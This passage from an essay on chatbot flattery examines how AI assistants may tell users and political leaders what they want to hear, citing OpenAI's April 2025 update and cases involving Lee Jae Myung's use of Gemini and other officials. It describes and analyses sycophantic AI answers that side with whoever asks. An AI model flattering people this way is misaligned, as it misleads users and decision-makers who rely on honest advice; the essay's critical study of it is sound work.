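The harm also depends on whom he would have asked instead. A sensible sister might have calmed him down, while an internet forum about surveillance might have done more damage than Claude. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of people mentioned seeking help elsewhere, from family, professionals or other sources. Some said they had turned to Claude because they couldn't reach or afford a professional, so their alternative may have been no advice at all. The transcripts also stop when the user closes the window, so the woman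 with the café plan could sign a lease the next morning without the assistant's maker learning of it.

Companies could learn more about the effects of flattery than outside researchers can. Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI gave a new version to some users and compared them with users who still had the old one, which is the start of a proper experiment. It measured whether people liked the model and how they used it. With users' consent, a company could also ask both groups a month later what they had decided and how it had turned out.

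### Leaders who consult chatbots

A head of government can now have both human and artificial flatterers. Little is publicly known about how leaders use chatbots, and most of it comes from what they choose to disclose. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in 2025 that he used AI tools, according to Il Blog di Beppe Grillo's *Quando il politico consulta ChatGPT, il caso del primo ministro svedese* (2025). That October, Major General William Taylor, who led the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that he had been using a chatbot to help him make better decisions.

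In March 2025, New Scientist published ChatGPT records it had obtained under Britain's freedom of information law, an exception to the usual voluntary disclosure. They showed that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick said on a podcast in July 2025 that conversations with chatbots had brought him close to breakthroughs in physics. Physics is not his field, and the claim sounds a good deal like inflated confidence, though nobody has published the conversations.

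American politicians vary in how much they disclose about their use of AI. Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, reports that Senator Tommy Tuberville consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects such as Medicare. President Donald Trump said in September 2026 that he used AI, but wouldn't say how. In Britain, a photographer caught an aide to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking ChatGPT to make a speech "a little more emotive", according to Lloyd (2026), in *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’*. That request was about style and gives little evidence of how Burnham makes decisions.

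The best-documented case involves South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung. In October 2026, critics objected to his inviting the heads of two agencies that investigate and prosecute crimes to cabinet meetings, because they feared for the agencies' independence. On 21 October, Lee posted an answer from Google's Gemini calling it sophistry to claim that the two officials may not attend. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reports that opposition politicians then shared Gemini answers that favoured their own side. The Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo ran a similar test, according to the Chinese news site Guancha in *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026). Gemini's answer was that such invitations were uncommon and that the officials were not, in principle, among those who attend.

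Lee had asked whether the officials could attend, while the newspaper asked whether inviting them was right. Gemini's answers look like those of Plutarch's flatterer, who agrees with whoever is speaking, but they could both be right, because a practice can be legal and still be unusual or unwise. A fair test would ask Gemini the same question many times, with wording that sometimes favors one answer and sometimes the other.

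Lee's office replied that he had only been checking legal facts. It added that he already believed the argument and had made it at a cabinet meeting on 13 October, as Park Ji-won reports in *靑 “대통령, AI에 국정 기대는 것 아냐* (2026). If so, Gemini didn't give him the belief. But Plutarch thought flattery worked best on people who had already half made up their minds, and a president looking for support is in that position. Publishing the answer could also discourage honest advice, because an official who disagreed would have to contradict the president's public evidence as well as the president. Lee still heard plenty of disagreement, some of it from civic groups friendly to his party, and he couldn't dismiss those critics.

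The AI scholar Joanna Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, argues that the more powerful people are, the more they need a network that holds them to account. For hard questions, Bryson recommends checking the sources a chatbot mentions, and also tries several independent models, preferably from different countries. Using several models helps against the peculiarities of any one of them, but less against a bias they share.

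A chatbot could be useful to a leader whose officials are frightened, since it has no career to lose. But it often lacks the facts those officials hide. Eisikovits and Turner give the example of a general who asks whether a division is ready for combat. A chatbot can answer only from reports the general's own staff have written. If Saddam Hussein had asked a chatbot about his seventy broken vehicles, and it had read Qusay's report, it would have told him that the vehicles worked.
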